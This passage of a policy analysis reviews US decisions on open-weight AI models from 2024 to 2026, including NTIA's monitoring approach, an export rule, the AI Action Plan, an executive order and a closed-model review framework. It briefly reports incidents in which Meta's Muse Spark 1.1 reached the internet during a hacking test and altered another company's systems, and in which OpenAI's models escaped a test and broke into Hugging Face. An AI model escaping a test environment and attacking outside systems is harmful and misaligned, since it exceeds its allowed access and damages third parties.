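The US government never tried such a ban. Between July 2024 and August 2026, two administrations made five main decisions relevant to published weights, and none stopped an American developer from publishing a model. The table compares these decisions with the example scheme in Gladstone's plan.

| Decision | Who is covered | What triggers it | Published weights |
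|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's example, March 2024 | Developers of powerful models | 10^24 FLOP, or 70% on MMLU | Presumably unlawful from Tier 3 |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Large models with dangerous abilities | Evidence that the added risk substantially outweighs the benefit | Lawful, with restrictions possible later |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Companies holding closed weights | More than 10^26 FLOP | Exempt |
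| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody | Nothing | Encouraged |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers who volunteer | A secret test of hacking ability | Not mentioned |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Developers of closed models who volunteer | "State-of-the-art" ability and a national security risk | Exempt |

There is no evidence that Gladstone's plan caused or prevented any of these decisions. Stability AI's filing to NTIA described the plan, but the executive summary and recommendations of NTIA's report do not mention it. Executive Order 14409 and the Action Plan's section on open models do not mention it either. It is unclear whether any other official document cites the plan. In June 2024, the State Department responded to press questions with a remark to The Washington Times about "differing views" on the risk, but the remark did not commit the department to anything.

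### NTIA's alternative to a ban

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring the field while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

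The NTIA report covers models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. NTIA agreed with Gladstone that a model counts even if its developer has added safeguards.

NTIA's *Recommendations* set out a three-step procedure that would begin with officials collecting evidence. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each one and list possible responses in advance. They would watch the best closed models especially closely, since these give a good idea of what open models will be able to do later. NTIA wanted independent or government audits of these closed models, and wanted the audits to be compulsory where an agency had the authority to require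 them.

Officials would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. They would also compare the danger that open weights add with their benefits.

If the added risk substantially outweighed the benefit, the government would act. It could let developers offer a model only as a hosted service, give the weights only to vetted researchers, or order websites to take down restricted weights. At the extreme, it could keep a model from the public even as a hosted service. It could instead restrict something other than the weights, such as the physical materials for a weapon.

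The joint British and American test on 41 Chrome flaws shows how this might work. Suppose officials had decided to consider restrictions once a model could exploit five of the flaws to run code of its own choosing. The best closed models exploited 20 on average, and the open model Kimi K3 exploited none. Officials would know that the danger was real but that open models did not yet pose it, and they could use the time to get the flaws patched or to prepare a restriction. The threshold of five is invented, but the procedure requires someone to set one.

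Open-weight models may catch up with the best closed models before the government can respond. NTIA published its report nine months after President Biden ordered it, while AISI's latest estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If an American company published the weights of the best model in the world, the government would have no such interval in which to prepare. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the models in question, and that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

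NTIA's approach avoids some problems with fixed thresholds. The agency pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several tests with about a ninth as many weights, which made it too small to meet the definition in NTIA's own report. Evo, a model that works with DNA and proteins, met most of the other criteria but is also too small, with about 7 billion weights. A regulator monitoring models for biological skill could catch one like Evo, which a threshold based on weights or FLOP would probably miss.

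A developer can calculate its training compute, but not whether officials will think that risks "substantially" outweigh benefits. Officials can also put off that judgement for as long as they like. The Trump administration rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the report, though CAISI has since done some of the measuring. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, which is an estimate of how long the government has to respond to a new capability before open models match it. The government has not published a threshold at which it would restrict weights.

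### An export rule for closed weights

In its last week, the Biden administration restricted some model weights, but only weights that developers kept private. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, alongside much larger changes to the controls on chips.

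A company would need a licence to send such weights to any other country if training took more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would refuse by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). The rule also covered some closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. A large exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export the weights without a licence unless the destination was under an arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

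The rule exempted all open-weight models, however much compute they had used, and closed models weaker than the best open one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold would therefore rise as developers published bigger models. If somebody published a leading model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the rule would no longer cover closed models trained with fewer. Llama 3.1 405B did not raise the starting threshold of 10^26 operations because it had used only 3.8×10^25.

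This is marginal-risk reasoning applied to export law. Once anyone can download a model, controlling a private one that is no better achieves little. Strangely, though, under the rule a company without a licence to send its closed model to one foreign customer could apparently have posted the same weights online for the whole world. Gladstone's scheme would presumably have made posting them a crime.

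The rule addressed Gladstone's worry about theft by letting companies store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security conditions, but it did not address the harder problem of what happens after weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

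The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. On 13 May the Trump administration said in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this left companies to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. BIS had intended it to rescind only parts of the old rule. "Rescinded" is therefore slightly too strong, because the administration abandoned the rule in practice but had not finished removing it from the books ten months after the announcement.

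### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its policy on open models on 23 July 2025. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, includes a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". It describes the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer", almost the opposite of Gladstone's position.

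The administration supported open models for the familiar reasons of privacy, research and independence from a single supplier. It added that open models might become global standards, so the leading ones should be American and reflect "American values". Gladstone AI had also wanted the United States to stay ahead, but it expected published weights to help the country's rivals catch up.

The administration's plan recommended making computing power easier to get. Customers who need a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with cloud companies, which most universities and many start-ups cannot afford. The plan proposed a financial market where they could buy computing time like other commodities, for immediate or later use. The administration also asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had proposed ways to decide when the government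 should restrict those models.

The newsletter Interconnects called this a shift in federal policy. It noted that Biden's executive order had said little about open models, and that NTIA had been far more positive about them but had less power to set the agenda. Policy changed less in practice than in tone, because Americans could already publish weights freely. The Action Plan also only made recommendations, so it gave developers no legal right to publish that would bind a later administration.

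### Executive Order 14409

By the following spring, officials were worried about AI that could hack. According to Tech Policy Press, some had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much weaker. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary review for models that pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

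This trigger tracks the danger more closely than Gladstone's because it measures what a model can do. But the threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The test also leaves out biology, where the case for restricting open weights is strongest. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Section 3(c) rules out using that part of the order to create mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Uploading weights is publication or distribution, so the order does not support a scheme like FAISA. But it does not rule out a licence requirement under another law, and ten days later Commerce used export law to impose one on Anthropic.

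The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws. Gladstone wanted penalties for developers as well. Punishing only attackers avoids penalizing people who publish weights, but it does little about attackers whom American police cannot identify or arrest.

The order does not mention open weights. On its face, it allowed a developer planning to publish a model's weights to ask for the same review as any other developer.

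### A review for closed models only

The administration changed that when it filled in the details. On 4 August 2026, White House staff showed the finished framework to a small group of AI companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that they had no plans to publish it. People briefed at the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models, and a clause bars reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. These people were unnamed, but Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption.

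During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers have little choice. That is easy to believe after the Fable 5 shutdown, at least for companies that make the most advanced closed models. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

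Officials told companies at the meeting that they might later extend the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, adds that open models might face review if their abilities improved sharply.

### Should open models have been exempt?

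One reason for the exemption is that the review could not have reached the strongest open models. The review depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, which Moonshot has little reason to seek. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If the review covered open models, probably only American ones would go through it. Just Security argues more broadly that shutting down American open-weight work would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China.

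The administration also had reason to worry about market power. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the developers of the leading closed models gain if open competitors face more scrutiny, and that Trump adviser David Sacks was among those who warned of regulatory capture. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. But exempting open models does not remove the concern about market power. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune (2026) that customers might come to prefer closed models because they looked "government-approved".

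The fullest case against the exemption is *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* by Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. Its main example is Meta's Muse Spark. A configuration mistake let Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet during a hacking test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework, the government could review version 1.1 but not version 1.2. An outside check would be worth more for version 1.2, because it cannot be withdrawn once its weights are published, though Meta might test it just as carefully on its own.

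The exemption is also easy to exploit. Every model is closed until somebody uploads its weights, so a developer could presumably avoid the review by saying it planned to publish them.

MacCarthy responds to the objection that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards afterwards. He says people can remove closed models' safeguards too, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is his weakest argument, since a company that hosts a model can watch for such attempts and block them. A better reply is that the government's test measures hacking ability, which a model has with or without safeguards, and which is more useful to know about an open model than how well its safeguards work.

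MacCarthy calls banning models simply for being open "a terrible idea", but he wants the government to outlaw models that fail their assessments. He accepts that determined people could still find the files, but thinks removing them from Hugging Face and the big cloud companies would make them as unattractive to ordinary users as other illegal goods on the dark web. His proposal is among the closest to Gladstone's of those made in 2026, though a failed test, rather than the amount of compute, would trigger the ban. He also thinks the United States would have more influence in talks with China if every model had to pass the same tests to enter the American market.

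The best defence of the exemption comes from NTIA's reasoning. If open models trail closed ones by several months, a government that reviews every leading closed model learns in advance what open models will soon be able to do, and can warn software companies before the weights appear. This works only for hacking, because the review tests for nothing else, and only while the lag lasts. It would fail if an American developer published a model at the frontier. Adding a review for the few open models that approach the frontier would take little work and affect almost no developers of open models.

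### Anthropic's position

In July 2026, during the argument over Chinese models, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and critics accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, three days after the letter, according to the trade site PPC Land. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good.

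Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He thinks open weights hardly affect this risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, is much closer to Gladstone's. He agrees that open models may be riskier than closed ones, but he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use them, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

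Amodei asks for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, deterring industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether a model behaves as intended. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons.

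He does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. A mandatory test would achieve little if the developer could publish anyway, so his proposal probably amounts to a ban on publishing the weights of models that fail. This ban would be narrower than Gladstone's scheme, which seems to keep all Tier 3 weights private regardless of test results. It would also rely on the kind of safety test that Gladstone advised regulators not to trust.

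Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that attackers will have the advantage in biology, and he wants tests to settle such questions. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open models safer.

Mishcon de Reya finds the security argument sound in principle, but notes that a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. It favors exempting weaker models, provided that AI companies do not set the thresholds alone. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is some evidence of good faith, since he acknowledges that it would shield American companies from competition. The testing rule could still help Anthropic, whose closed models already face government review while competitors' open models do not.

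The law firm's other objection is about an accident in July, when OpenAI's closed models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. The Daily Signal cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, while the defenders' commercial models still restricted the skills they needed. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable tools, including open ones, but it does not show that open models need less testing.

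An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company had not described. The spokesperson also said that China's progress was not a reason to oppose openness.

### From August to November 2026

The administration's support for open models had limits. In August the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security, and Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was not among them. The omission is weak evidence of official indifference, because a list of broad technologies wouldn't necessarily mention one way of releasing a model.

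By mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) described technical defences by American companies, limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

Officials liked the disclosure rule they were discussing in November partly because it avoided new restrictions that might anger Beijing or the industry, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule would apply to companies that use Chinese models, and American developers could still publish weights.
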